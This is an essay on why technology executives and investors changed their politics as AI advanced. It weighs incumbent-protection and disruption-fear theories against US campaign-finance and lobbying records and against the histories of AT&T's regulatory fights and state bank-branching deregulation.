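# How technology executives and investors changed their politics as AI advanced

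## Two explanations, and the records that can test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of American politics in the years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The people who build and finance AI systems changed their political behaviour over the same period, putting large sums into election campaigns, hiring lobbyists and taking public positions on laws that would govern their products. Some of those positions changed greatly. OpenAI asked the US Congress for a licensing system in 2023 and later opposed state rules on AI. Anthropic, a rival developer, has kept asking for regulation.

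There are two main explanations for changes like these. Incumbent protection is the view that established firms seek rules that burden their rivals, or resist rules that burden themselves, to keep their profits. Disruption fear is the view that people change their politics because they expect a technology to destroy their own position or harm society at large. Economists developed both ideas by studying older industries, including railways. Legislators should be suspicious of a safety bill's corporate backers if they think the bill mostly protects the largest companies from competition, but should probably listen to them if they think the backers honestly fear their own products.

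"Elite" here means chief executives, founders, large investors and senior politicians, who can each shift a policy or an election more or less on their own. It excludes ordinary employees, although their donations appear in the same public records. "Perceived disruption" means a person's expectation, when they act, that a technology will overturn their own position or the wider society. The expectation doesn't have to be correct, because an executive who wrongly believes that a new technology will ruin the company has the same reason to lobby as one who is right.

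### Incumbent protection

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people in ways no private citizen can, and Stigler reasoned that firms would try to use that power. They can ask for cash subsidies, control over the entry of competitors, measures that suppress substitute products or promote complementary ones, or fixed prices. Cash is usually a poor choice because new firms enter and claim a share, which is why, on Stigler's account, American oil refiners preferred import quotas to subsidies. Control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

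Politicians grant these favours because they need votes and resources, and an industry can provide both. The public rarely resists, because each voter loses too little from a given quota or licence to bother learning about it, while the industry stands to gain a lot. Later writers called the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

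Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every American state put on truck weights in the early 1930s. He found looser limits in states where railways hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so took no business from the railway.

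Carrigan and Coglianese review Stigler's article and its critics in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. They point out that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. If so, a lawmaker concerned only with the public would have set the same limits. They add that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications within about a decade of the article, which fits badly with a theory in which industries acquire regulation to keep competitors out. A critic writing in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, calls the "as a rule" claim false and would accept it only for "some important cases". That weaker version seems right, and it is reason enough to ask in each case whether the industry sought regulation for its own benefit.

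Carrigan and Coglianese's most important objection for AI is that Stigler assumed, without showing, that the industry's interest conflicts with the public's. A rule can shut out small competitors and also prevent accidents, so evidence that a company profits from a safety rule does not settle whether the rule is good. Writers who apply the capture argument to AI sometimes overlook this. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a specific technology entrench incumbents, and that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much harm the same rules prevent.

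Stigler's account also does not explain very well why a firm would want a costly rule that binds the firm itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains this by comparing two ways of hurting a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices below cost to drive out a rival loses money at once, usually faster than the smaller rival does, and hopes to recover it later. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because a competitor with higher costs produces less, and the dominant firm can then charge more or take a larger market share. The paper lists government regulation as one way to do this. A compulsory product standard, for example, may cost a dominant firm almost nothing while it shuts others out.

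Their condition is that the strategy is profitable if, with the dominant firm's output held constant, the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost does. The rise in price depends on how much the rule adds to the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and on how easily customers can do without the product. If they can easily do without it, the price hardly rises and the firm has little to gain.

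Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is probably fixed, because a company pays for an audit or a safety report once, however many customers it has. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it doesn't affect prices the way a variable cost does. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. With a purely fixed cost, the incumbent gains mainly when rivals close or new ones decide not to start.

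### Disruption fear

The theory behind disruption fear began as a criticism of the idea that firms block new technology to protect their profits. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, called that idea the economic-losers hypothesis and raised two problems with it. First, groups that lose only income have seldom stopped a major technology. The Luddites, skilled weavers whom machines put out of work, tried and failed. Second, a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds, which would leave the group richer. It will block the technology only if it expects to lose its political power too, because it could then no longer rely on anyone to compensate it. Acemoglu and Robinson call such groups political losers.

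Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government. A rival arrives with a better technology, and the monopolist can block it at a cost C. If it blocks, it keeps power with probability q. If it lets the technology in, it keeps power with probability s, which is no higher than q. Write T for what power is worth in taxes on citizens, Π for the old monopoly profit, and R for what a ruler could collect by taxing the new producer. The monopolist blocks when

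(q − s)T + Π − sR > C.

Suppose the monopolist is sure to keep power whatever happens, so that q and s both equal 1. The left side then reduces to Π − R. If the new technology is enough of an improvement, this is negative and the monopolist lets it in. As s falls, blocking becomes more attractive, because the monopolist is more likely to lose both the taxes on citizens and the chance to tax the newcomer.

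Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of railways. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of track and Britain 9,797, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners in all three European countries stood to lose economically from industry. In Britain they felt secure in power and did not resist it. In the Russian and Habsburg empires, the ruling elites thought industry would bring political upheaval, and they obstructed it. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for this difference speculative, and a comparison of four countries cannot prove much.

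In a later version, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) found that elites are most likely to block change when they have a position worth defending and a real prospect of losing it. Resistance does not simply grow with an elite's power, because a secure elite has nothing to fear from change, while one facing intense competition has to innovate or be thrown out. An outside threat also makes elites less likely to block change. Defeat in the Crimean War, for example, persuaded Russia's rulers that they had to modernize.

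These models describe rulers and landowners, who could forbid a railway. A technology investor has to persuade or pay somebody who holds office, so the theory carries over to AI by analogy only. It also deals with a single fear, the fear of losing power, and people in the AI industry talk about other things as well. Three kinds of fear need separating:

- Fear of displacement, which is closest to Acemoglu and Robinson's. The actor expects the technology to take away a position, whether that is a company's place in its market or a politician's hold on office.
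- Fear of social harm. The actor expects other people to suffer, through accidents, misuse or mass unemployment, and would accept a personal cost to prevent it.
- Fear of backlash. The actor expects voters and politicians to turn on the industry, and wants to calm them or get in ahead of them.

Fear of displacement overlaps with incumbent protection, and no definition separates them completely, but the source of the threat is a workable way to distinguish them. A company that wants to burden particular competitors is protecting its position, while a company or politician that expects to be displaced by the technology itself, whoever sells it, is acting on fear. Fear of backlash poses a different problem because it can lead a firm to support regulation or oppose it. One executive might endorse a mild law to prevent a harsh one, and another with the same worry might pay to defeat every candidate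 who favours any law. Of these fears, only fear of social harm clearly predicts that people will give something up.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One large AI developer competes with ten small ones, each earning $5 million a year. A legislature proposes a safety rule that would cost every developer a fixed sum F of $20 million a year. The small firms could not pay and would close. Their customers would move to the large developer, which would gain G, or $50 million a year. Its net benefit would be G − F, or $30 million a year, so it supports the rule. The net benefit would be the same whether or not its executives care about safety.

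The large developer benefits only if F is neither too small nor too large. If the rule costs $4 million, the small firms survive, G drops to zero, and the large developer is $4 million worse off. If it costs $60 million, the small firms close, but the large developer pays more than it gains. So a company interested only in protection will back this rule when it costs between $5 million and $50 million, and oppose it when it costs less or more. A firm may therefore campaign for one AI law and against another without being confused or dishonest about what it wants.

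Now take a developer that is afraid. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it L, $2 billion, in lawsuits and lost business. It expects the rule to cut that chance to 3 percent. The rule is then worth L times the reduction in probability:

$2 billion × 0.02 = $40 million a year.

The developer will pay up to that amount, so it supports the $20 million rule even if every competitor stays in business. A company with both motives supports the rule when G plus the value of the reduced risk exceeds F.

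Suppose the legislature then exempts small firms. The ten competitors stay open, so G falls to zero. The developer that wanted protection from competitors now pays $20 million and gains nothing, so it switches from support to opposition. The frightened developer still comes out $20 million ahead, as long as the danger lies with large developers, so it keeps supporting the rule. An exemption therefore distinguishes the two motives, whereas both developers would support a rule that covered every firm.

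This test can mislead in two ways. First, if small developers account for three quarters of the reduction in risk, a rule that exempts them is worth only $10 million to the frightened firm. The firm will oppose that rule too, and its stated position will be the same as that of a company trying to crush its small competitors. Second, a large firm can use the rule to gain on other large firms. If one already runs safety audits, it would pay only $2 million more to comply, while a rival that has never run one might have to delay its products for a few months. The first firm would then gain customers whether or not small developers were exempt. Support for a rule that exempts small developers is therefore good evidence that a firm isn't trying to crush them, but weaker evidence that it isn't acting out of self-interest.

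An exemption is also poor evidence of what the large firms wanted. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Legislators may write an exemption into an AI bill for the same reason, without help from any large company. The relevant evidence is how the large companies behave after the exemption is added.

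L also depends on what the actor believes. An executive who thinks AI could kill millions of people can set L so high that any F looks small, and outsiders can't check the figure, so fear could explain support for any rule at all. Spending money or giving up sales is better evidence of such a belief than stating it, though even expensive actions can be good publicity.

### Where the predictions differ

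| | Incumbent protection | Disruption fear |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the actor backs | Licences and high fixed costs that keep competitors out; no rules that fall mainly on the actor | Rules that reduce the feared harm, even at a cost to the actor; under fear of backlash, mild rules that forestall harsh ones |
| Whom those rules cover | Everyone, or newcomers only | Whoever creates the danger, including the actor alone |
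| When the actor moves | After a bill, a lawsuit or a new competitor threatens profits | After an advance in what the technology can do, or a turn in public opinion |
| Who moves first | Firms with the largest profits to defend | People who see the technology up close, and people whose position is valuable but insecure |

"Newcomers only" in the table refers to a grandfather clause, which excuses existing firms from a new requirement. It is the reverse of a small-firm exemption. A company's request for a grandfather clause is fairly strong evidence that it wants protection from new competitors.

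The row on timing is easy to misread, though it is the most tempting to use because donations and lobbying reports are dated. When a striking new AI system frightens the public and legislators respond with bills, an executive may within months be reacting to both the technology and the bills. Dates help most when one came without the other, such as a regulatory threat in a quiet period for the technology, or a big technical advance while no serious bill was pending.

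### Motives that have nothing to do with either

An executive may change parties for reasons other than protecting a market or fearing AI. The simplest is ideology, since some people give to candidates they agree with and switch when their own views change or a party moves away from them. Others seek access, giving money to whoever holds power in order to be heard, whatever their own views. A founder may also change sides out of resentment over a proposed tax, an antitrust suit or the government's treatment of cryptocurrency firms, without thinking about AI.

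*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews research that helps distinguish donations driven by ideology from those meant to gain access. Corporate political action committees (PACs), which collect money from a company's employees and shareholders and pass it to candidates, have historically given to both parties according to their chances of winning. Individuals mostly give to one party, and large individual donors fall somewhere in between. One study it reviews found that directors and executives supply 19 percent of all federal campaign donations, and that their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11 percent when the member joins a committee that matters to their firm. This means that some of what executives give as private citizens serves their company's interests. But with a rise of only 11 percent, conviction could still explain much of their giving. Surveys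 of technology founders are useful here because the founders report their beliefs directly.

Technology companies may also seek regulation to reduce their own risk and legal uncertainty, a motive related to incumbent protection but distinct from it. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, suggests that they often do, and gives the patchwork of state privacy bills as an example. A firm facing many different state laws might accept a fairly strict national law to have a single set of rules. It would benefit even if no competitor were hurt, though it might benefit more if the national law were weak.

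### What the filings contain

Most of the evidence on money comes from two sets of American records. Campaign committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Lobbyists file reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995.

The campaign reports are a good record of direct gifts. Donors to federal candidates state their occupation and employer, so a researcher can add up how much a company's staff gave and to whom. Federal law has barred corporations from giving to federal candidates since 1907. Their PACs can give within tight limits, but may take no more than $5,000 a year from one person. Because of these rules, the largest sums go elsewhere.

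They go mainly to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to *Citizens United*, the January 2010 Supreme Court ruling that permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to *SpeechNow*, which followed it. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, they may accept unlimited money from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains that federal contractors and foreign nationals may not contribute. Super PACs must register and publish reports like any other committee.

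Their spending must also be independent of the candidate, and the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* treats this independence as the basis of their freedom to spend. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a 2024 FEC opinion that loosened this condition by not counting the cost of scripts and leaflets for door-to-door canvassing as coordinated spending. Later that year, America PAC, the super PAC of Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk, canvassed for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 election.

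A super PAC names its donors, but a donor can be another organisation. A nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may do some political work and never has to name its donors publicly. If one gives $10 million to a super PAC, the FEC report will list the nonprofit but not the people who supplied the money. Politics cannot legally be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, and Bombardini and Trebbi put the limit at half of its spending. They also show how a chain of these nonprofits can get around the limit. The first spends 50 cents of a dollar on politics and grants the other 50 to a second, since the grant does not count as political. The second spends 25 cents on politics and passes on 25. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1, so a long enough chain can put nearly the whole dollar into politics without publicly naming the donors.

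Lobbying disclosures come out every quarter. Each lists the client, the topics, the total fees or expenses, and the agency or house of Congress that the lobbyist approached, but not the official. The lobbyist does not have to state which side the client took, which is a serious gap here because a company that lobbied for an AI bill and one that lobbied against it can file reports that look identical. The total is also not broken down by topic, so a company that lobbied on taxes, chips and AI reports one sum for all three.

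Many people who influence policy never appear in these reports. Someone who spends less than 20 percent of their time lobbying for a client does not have to register. Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats, joined a lobbying firm as a "special policy adviser" in 2005 but did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. This gap matters especially for AI, where policy staff outnumber registered lobbyists. Bombardini and Trebbi propose abolishing the 20 percent rule and requiring lobbyists to name each official they contact.

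A rich committee can influence a legislator without spending any money. It can let the legislator know that it will fund an opponent if a certain bill advances. If the legislator believes the threat and drops the bill, the filings for that race will show no spending by the committee. Spending totals will therefore tend to understate the power of a committee that has already shown it will carry out such a threat.

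The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which should police the campaign reports, has also lacked the quorum it needs to meet and examine possible violations. CBS News, in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), reported in October 2026 that the commission was down to two members. By early December it had gone 19 months without a quorum, its longest such stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The commission has had no quorum at any time since Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025.

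## Telecommunications: how AT&T used regulation against new rivals

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. It asked for regulation in 1907, when independent companies were competing for its customers, and looked to regulators for protection again in the 1960s, when microwave radio and computers brought new competitors. By the 1990s, after a court settlement had broken it up, it was arguing against such protection.

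### Universal service in exchange for monopoly

The Bell telephone patents expired in 1894, and thousands of independent companies built networks. Their lines did not connect with those of the Bell System (AT&T and its local companies), so many businesses needed two telephones. Two subscriptions cost more but reached more people. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) gives the example of Indianapolis, where a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business that subscribed to both networks paid $94 and could reach 21,000.

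Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, wanted to end this arrangement. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". By universal service he meant that every telephone user should be able to call every other, on one network under one company's control. AT&T later used the phrase to mean a subsidized telephone in every home. Vail reasoned that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, and that competing networks reduce this value by dividing subscribers between them. Customers would worry about a monopoly's prices, so he offered to let the government regulate AT&T's rates and service. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *One Policy, One System, Universal Service* quotes him as saying that aggressive competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other". According to *The United States*, a history of the country's telephone industry,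 he also embraced regulation to avoid antitrust suits.

This looks like a very clear case of what Stigler described, an industry acquiring its own regulation. Mueller is more generous to Vail and considers universal service a coherent set of principles about how to run a network. He also points out that voters and city councils usually approved when competing local networks merged. Both readings can be true, since a monopolist may sincerely believe in the advantages of monopoly.

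Vail bought competitors so quickly that AT&T ran into legal and political trouble. By the end of 1913 the company faced lawsuits in almost every state and a federal antitrust case, and the Postmaster General was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalize long-distance lines. On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the Justice Department a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. It promised that AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing local exchanges, and open its long-distance lines to independent companies on certain conditions.

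The independents celebrated, but the conditions made the third promise nearly useless. It applied only to exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and 95 percent of calls went a shorter distance. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, two to three times the surcharge that state commissions usually set. Its subscribers could then call Bell subscribers but not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted these terms. The promise on acquisitions slowed AT&T's purchases until the companies began swapping territories with the government's consent. Congress removed the restriction in 1921.

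Of the three kinds of fear, fear of backlash explains the letter best. No new technology threatened AT&T in 1913. Its executives gave up something they could spare in order to stop politicians from taking the long-distance network.

### Attached devices

AT&T's tariffs, the prices and conditions it filed with regulators, banned telephone attachments that the telephone company had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. When AT&T warned sellers and users that the tariff prohibited the cup, the maker complained at the end of 1948 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephones. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later, ruling that the cup made voices harder to understand.

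A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, noted that the telephone companies did not object when a customer cupped a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice just as much. He wrote that a subscriber could use a telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

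AT&T fought the Hush-A-Phone for eight years, even though the device took no calls away from AT&T and replaced none of its telephones, and so had practically no effect on its prices. Neither lost profit nor fear of a new technology explains the fight very well, unless AT&T's lawyers expected one exception to lead to others.

Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It held an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle and passed sound between the telephone and a two-way radio, so a caller could talk to somebody in a truck or on an oil field. AT&T cut off customers who used it, and Carter sued. The court sent the question to the FCC, where AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the telephone system without absolute control over every part. Commissioner Johnson (1968) wrote for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* that AT&T had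 not shown why it must prohibit harmless devices. The FCC struck down the whole tariff provision against outside devices but left AT&T free to propose technical standards.

Carter had sold only about 3,500 Carterfones to dealers by 1966. But the ruling covered every kind of attachment, including answering machines, office switchboards and computer modems, so it exposed AT&T's equipment business to competition for the first time in decades.

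AT&T's response was surprisingly friendly. Its chairman, H.I. Romnes, said "the more the merrier" and announced that customers could attach their own equipment through a protective coupler, a small box that AT&T would install and maintain. AT&T charged for the box, which made rivals' equipment more expensive to use, because customers who rented AT&T's equipment did not need one. Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* traces the policy to a committee of AT&T engineers who were wary of outsiders and "clothed their fear of the unknown in specific scenarios for disaster". They decided to charge for the couplers because they didn't think ordinary ratepayers should bear the cost of other people's experiments. Temin thinks they never considered how this would look to a judge in an antitrust case.

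The engineers' fear was probably sincere, but AT&T had evidence against it. Military bases and television networks had connected their own equipment for years without apparent trouble. The couplers proved unnecessary, and the FCC later replaced them with a system for registering equipment.

### Microwave and the long-distance subsidy

Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) was a more serious problem because it threatened the way AT&T set its prices. AT&T charged the same for all calls of the same distance, even though calls between remote towns cost far more to carry than calls between big cities, where heavy traffic lowered the cost of each call. Long-distance revenue also paid for part of the local network, which kept household bills down.

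Suppose a call between two big cities costs any company 20 cents to carry. AT&T charges 35 cents and uses the other 15 to hold down local bills. A newcomer that owes nothing toward local bills can charge 25 cents and still make a profit, a practice AT&T called cream-skimming. AT&T must then either match that price, which cuts its contribution to local bills from 15 cents to 5, or lose the customer and the whole 15 cents. Either way, local rates have to rise or AT&T's profits have to fall.

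MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave line between St. Louis and Chicago and rent capacity to businesses that wanted private connections between their offices. The FCC approved it in 1969 by four votes to three. By the middle of 1970 the FCC had received nearly 2,000 applications for similar systems, most of them from MCI's affiliates, and it decided to admit the applicants as a class. Its staff predicted that competition would affect only AT&T's private-line business, about 3 percent of its revenue. Temin calls this prediction nonsense. He writes that AT&T's warnings were self-serving and that the FCC wrongly concluded they were also incorrect. In 1975 MCI began to offer ordinary dialled long-distance calls through a service called Execunet.

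AT&T could not easily respond with lower prices. A general cut in private-line prices would have reduced what it earned from existing customers, and Temin doubts that the FCC would have allowed one. A cut on the St. Louis route alone would have raised complaints of discrimination. Regulation, which had kept competitors out for half a century, now made it harder for AT&T to compete on price.

The subsidy was newer than AT&T suggested. Mueller shows that regulators assigned only about 3 percent of local network costs to interstate calls in 1950, roughly in line with actual use, and 7 percent in 1965. The Ozark Plan, a formula adopted in 1970, in effect counted each interstate minute three times. If interstate calls made up 5 percent of the minutes on local lines, long-distance customers would pay about 15 percent of the cost of those lines. In 1980 dollars, the average monthly charge for a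 home telephone fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980. MCI paid nothing extra toward the subsidy and rented local lines at the subsidized rate. Regulators therefore increased new long-distance companies' advantage in the same years that they let them into the market.

### The Bell Bill

John deButts, who became AT&T's chairman in 1972, rejected Romnes's accommodating approach. In September 1973 he told a meeting of state utility regulators that he opposed competition and would take the case for monopoly to the public. MCI filed an antitrust suit in March 1974, and that November the Justice Department filed its own, asking a court to break the company up. AT&T fought the government's suit and asked Congress for legislation to help it. According to History of Computer Communications' *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T*, deButts thought the push for this legislation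 might be AT&T's most important public affairs effort ever.

The Consumer Communications Reform Act of 1976, known as the Bell Bill, would have declared duplicate telephone facilities contrary to the public interest. It would have barred the FCC from licensing a specialized carrier such as MCI unless the carrier's service was unlike anything a telephone or telegraph company offered. States would have gained authority over rates for equipment attached to the telephone network, a market the FCC had just opened to competition. Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real* singled out a provision that would have let AT&T buy the companies the bill put out of business.

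AT&T justified all this in the name of universal service, which now meant affordable telephones for everyone. Its consultant Eugene Rostow told Congress in 1975 that the Communications Act of 1934 was meant to have a monopoly provide this service. Mueller searched the records of that law and found no discussion of how many households had telephones. At least 80 percent of households already had a telephone by 1965, when the large subsidies began.

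In *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, a bulletin of the conservative Heritage Foundation, Williams (1977) reports that AT&T spent more than $2.5 million lobbying for the bill in 1976. The independent telephone companies, whose predecessors had fought Vail, also supported the bill because they too had local monopolies to defend. In May 1976, five carriers, including MCI and Southern Pacific Communications, formed the Ad Hoc Committee for Competitive Telecommunications to oppose the bill, with a budget of $270,000 a year. Associations of equipment makers and small computer firms joined the opposition. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired New York's utility commission, called the bill "an abomination".

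The bill attracted respectable support in Congress in 1976, and eight representatives and two senators sponsored its reintroduction in January 1977. By July it was a low priority in subcommittees. History of Computer Communications blames AT&T for leaving no room for compromise in the bill and for introducing it in a way that offended Lionel Van Deerlin, who led the House subcommittee on communications. He held hearings on competition in general, which pushed the bill aside. FCC staff had also told Congress in September 1976 that the new carriers and equipment suppliers earned $194 million in 1975, about half of one percent of the industry's $35.3 billion. Their small share must have made it harder to persuade legislators that they were about to ruin the telephone system, even if, as Temin believes, the long-run danger to AT&T's prices was real.

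Congress never passed the law AT&T wanted. Charles Brown replaced deButts in February 1979 and announced, "I am a competitor." In January 1982 he settled the Justice Department's suit by agreeing to give up the local telephone companies. They became seven regional Bell companies on 1 January 1984, and AT&T kept the long-distance business.

### One industry, two lobbies

AT&T's breakup split the old telephone lobby by business model. The regional Bells owned the wires into homes and offices and wanted to sell long-distance service. AT&T and MCI sold long distance and wanted to offer local calls, which they could do cheaply only by renting the Bells' wires. For several years each side helped block bills that favoured the other. A U.S. Senate report on the 1995 bill listed Bell entry into long distance and competition in local service among the main issues.

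The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let newcomers rent the Bell companies' local lines at prices that state commissions would set based on cost. It also let a Bell company sell long distance in a state once it had satisfied the FCC that its local market there was open to competition. Before approving, the FCC also had to apply a public interest test and give substantial weight to the Attorney General's opinion (Reams and Manz, *Federal Telecommunications Law*, 1997). A Bell company therefore had a reason to accept lower rents on its lines, because they improved its chance of entering the long-distance market.

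AT&T's reversal is the best evidence in this history that a company's commercial position drives its politics. In 1976 it told Congress that connecting competitors to its network would damage the telephone system. Twenty years later, when it no longer owned the local network, it wanted regulators to make the network's owners rent it out at low prices.

### Did campaign money change the price?

The 1996 law also created an unusually good opportunity to study political money, because fifty state commissions were each setting a price for the same pair of copper wires from a switching office to a customer. Every dollar off the price moved money from local companies to newcomers. By January 2003 the monthly price in the densest areas was $2.59 in Illinois, $7.70 in New York and $12.14 in Texas, a wider range than differences in cost could plausibly explain.

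De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, asked whether campaign contributions did. The 2005 working paper by de Figueiredo and Edwards sets out their method in detail. They collected more than 53,000 contributions from telecommunications interests to candidates for state legislatures, worth over $22 million. Legislators do not set line prices, but they influence the commissions that do, through budgets, appointments and oversight. For each state and two-year election cycle from 1997 to 2002, de Figueiredo and Edwards calculated the newcomers' share of the money, and then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

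price = α + β × (newcomers' share) + controls + state effect + cycle effect + error.

The controls include which party held the legislature and how the state regulated retail rates. The state effect accounts for anything about a state that did not change over the period, such as its geography, so the estimate depends on changes within each state over time. The estimate of β is about −6.0, or −5.5 in an alternative version. If the newcomers' share of contributions rises by ten percentage points, the monthly price falls by 55 to 60 cents, a little over 4 percent of the average price of $13.39.

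It is harder to say whether the money caused the lower prices. The relationship disappears without the state effects, and even with them, some other change within a state could explain it. For example, if a city's economy booms, newcomers keen to enter may give more to legislators at the same time as the commission decides, for its own reasons, to encourage competition. Low prices could also lead to larger contributions by making newcomers richer and more generous, although de Figueiredo and Edwards found that past prices did not predict later contributions.

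They tried two further checks. First, they replaced each contribution share with its third of the sample (lowest, middle or highest). This is a fairly weak check because whatever distorts the share will usually also distort which third it falls in, and the abstract of the 2007 version no longer mentions it. Second, they calculated that unmeasured influences would have to be more than five times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This is reassuring if the measured influences were well chosen.

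The Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*, however, summarizes a study in which Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and a colleague found that firms do not systematically benefit when a candidate they gave to wins. That study averages over firms in general. Money may well have more influence on an issue like line prices, a technical matter that few voters followed and two well-funded groups cared about intensely. The telephone result is good evidence that contributions can affect a narrow regulatory decision, but much weaker evidence that they affect prominent laws.

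### Protection or fear of displacement

AT&T was defending a valuable position and had good reason to expect to lose it, so its lobbying in the 1970s is consistent with both explanations. The dates don't help much in choosing between them, because the Bell Bill followed new technology, unfavourable FCC rulings and two antitrust suits, all within a few years.

The threat to AT&T came from a new competitor rather than a new technology. AT&T had used microwave radio itself long before MCI applied for a licence. Temin attributes MCI's lower construction costs to cheaper building methods and non-union crews, and says the dispute was about price. The Bell Bill would have let AT&T buy its competitors' microwave systems, which makes little sense for a company that feared the technology. AT&T wanted to protect its position as the incumbent by being the only company selling it.

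The public-interest part of AT&T's argument was half right. Local rates rose considerably after the breakup, as the company had warned. But the share of households with a telephone kept growing, so competition did not end universal service as AT&T had defined it.

Neither explanation accounts for the differences between AT&T's chairmen. Romnes, who came from engineering and Bell Labs, welcomed attached equipment in 1968. DeButts had made his career in the local operating companies, where managers regarded monopoly as a public service, and he fought every form of competition. Brown gave up that fight in 1979, while the antitrust suits were still pending and MCI was still growing. The company's interests were much the same under all three men, but its politics depended a good deal on which of them was in charge.

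## Banking: how new technology weakened the defenders of old rules

The fight over bank branches involved thousands of banks and dozens of state legislatures, so any one executive's character matters much less than it did at AT&T. For generations, small American banks kept the rules that protected them, then lost those rules within about twenty years. New technology seems to have been part of the reason, because it made the rules less worth defending.

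### Why states kept banks small

States first limited where banks could operate as a way to raise money. The Constitution stopped states from issuing paper money or taxing interstate commerce, so in the early nineteenth century they sold bank charters (licences to run a bank), taxed banks and bought shares in them. Kroszner and Strahan report in *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999) that a dozen states got more than 10 percent of their revenue from banks, and Massachusetts and Delaware got more than half. States earned no charter fees from banks chartered elsewhere, so they kept those banks out. Within their borders, they gave banks local monopolies and took a share of the profits.

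In 1970 every state still barred out-of-state banks, and most limited branches within the state. Sixteen states had unit banking laws, which generally prohibited branches altogether. Small local banks gained most from these rules, which kept large banks with lower costs from opening nearby. Borrowers paid higher interest rates as a result.

### Thirty-nine states

States usually removed the limits in three steps. First they let a holding company own several banks. These banks had to stay separate, so a customer of one could not reach her deposits at another. Next they let the company turn the banks it owned or bought into branches of a single bank. Finally they let banks open new branches anywhere in the state. Kroszner and Strahan date deregulation by the second step, branching through mergers, because it had by far the largest effect on banks' efficiency and on economic growth. Eleven states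 and the District of Columbia had taken that step before 1970, and the other 39 states took it at very different times.

| Period | States that first allowed branching through mergers |
|---|---|
| 1970–79 | Vermont (1970), Maine (1975), New York (1976), New Jersey (1977), Virginia (1978), Ohio (1979) |
| 1980–84 | Connecticut (1980), Alabama and Utah (1981), Pennsylvania (1982), Georgia (1983), Massachusetts (1984) |
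| 1985–87 | Nebraska, Oregon, Tennessee and Washington (1985), Hawaii and Mississippi (1986), Kansas, Michigan, New Hampshire, North Dakota and West Virginia (1987) |
| 1988–89 | Florida, Illinois, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming (1988), Indiana (1989) |
| 1990–94 | Kentucky, Missouri, Montana and Wisconsin (1990), Colorado and New Mexico (1991), Minnesota (1993), Arkansas (1994) |
| Not by 1994 | Iowa |

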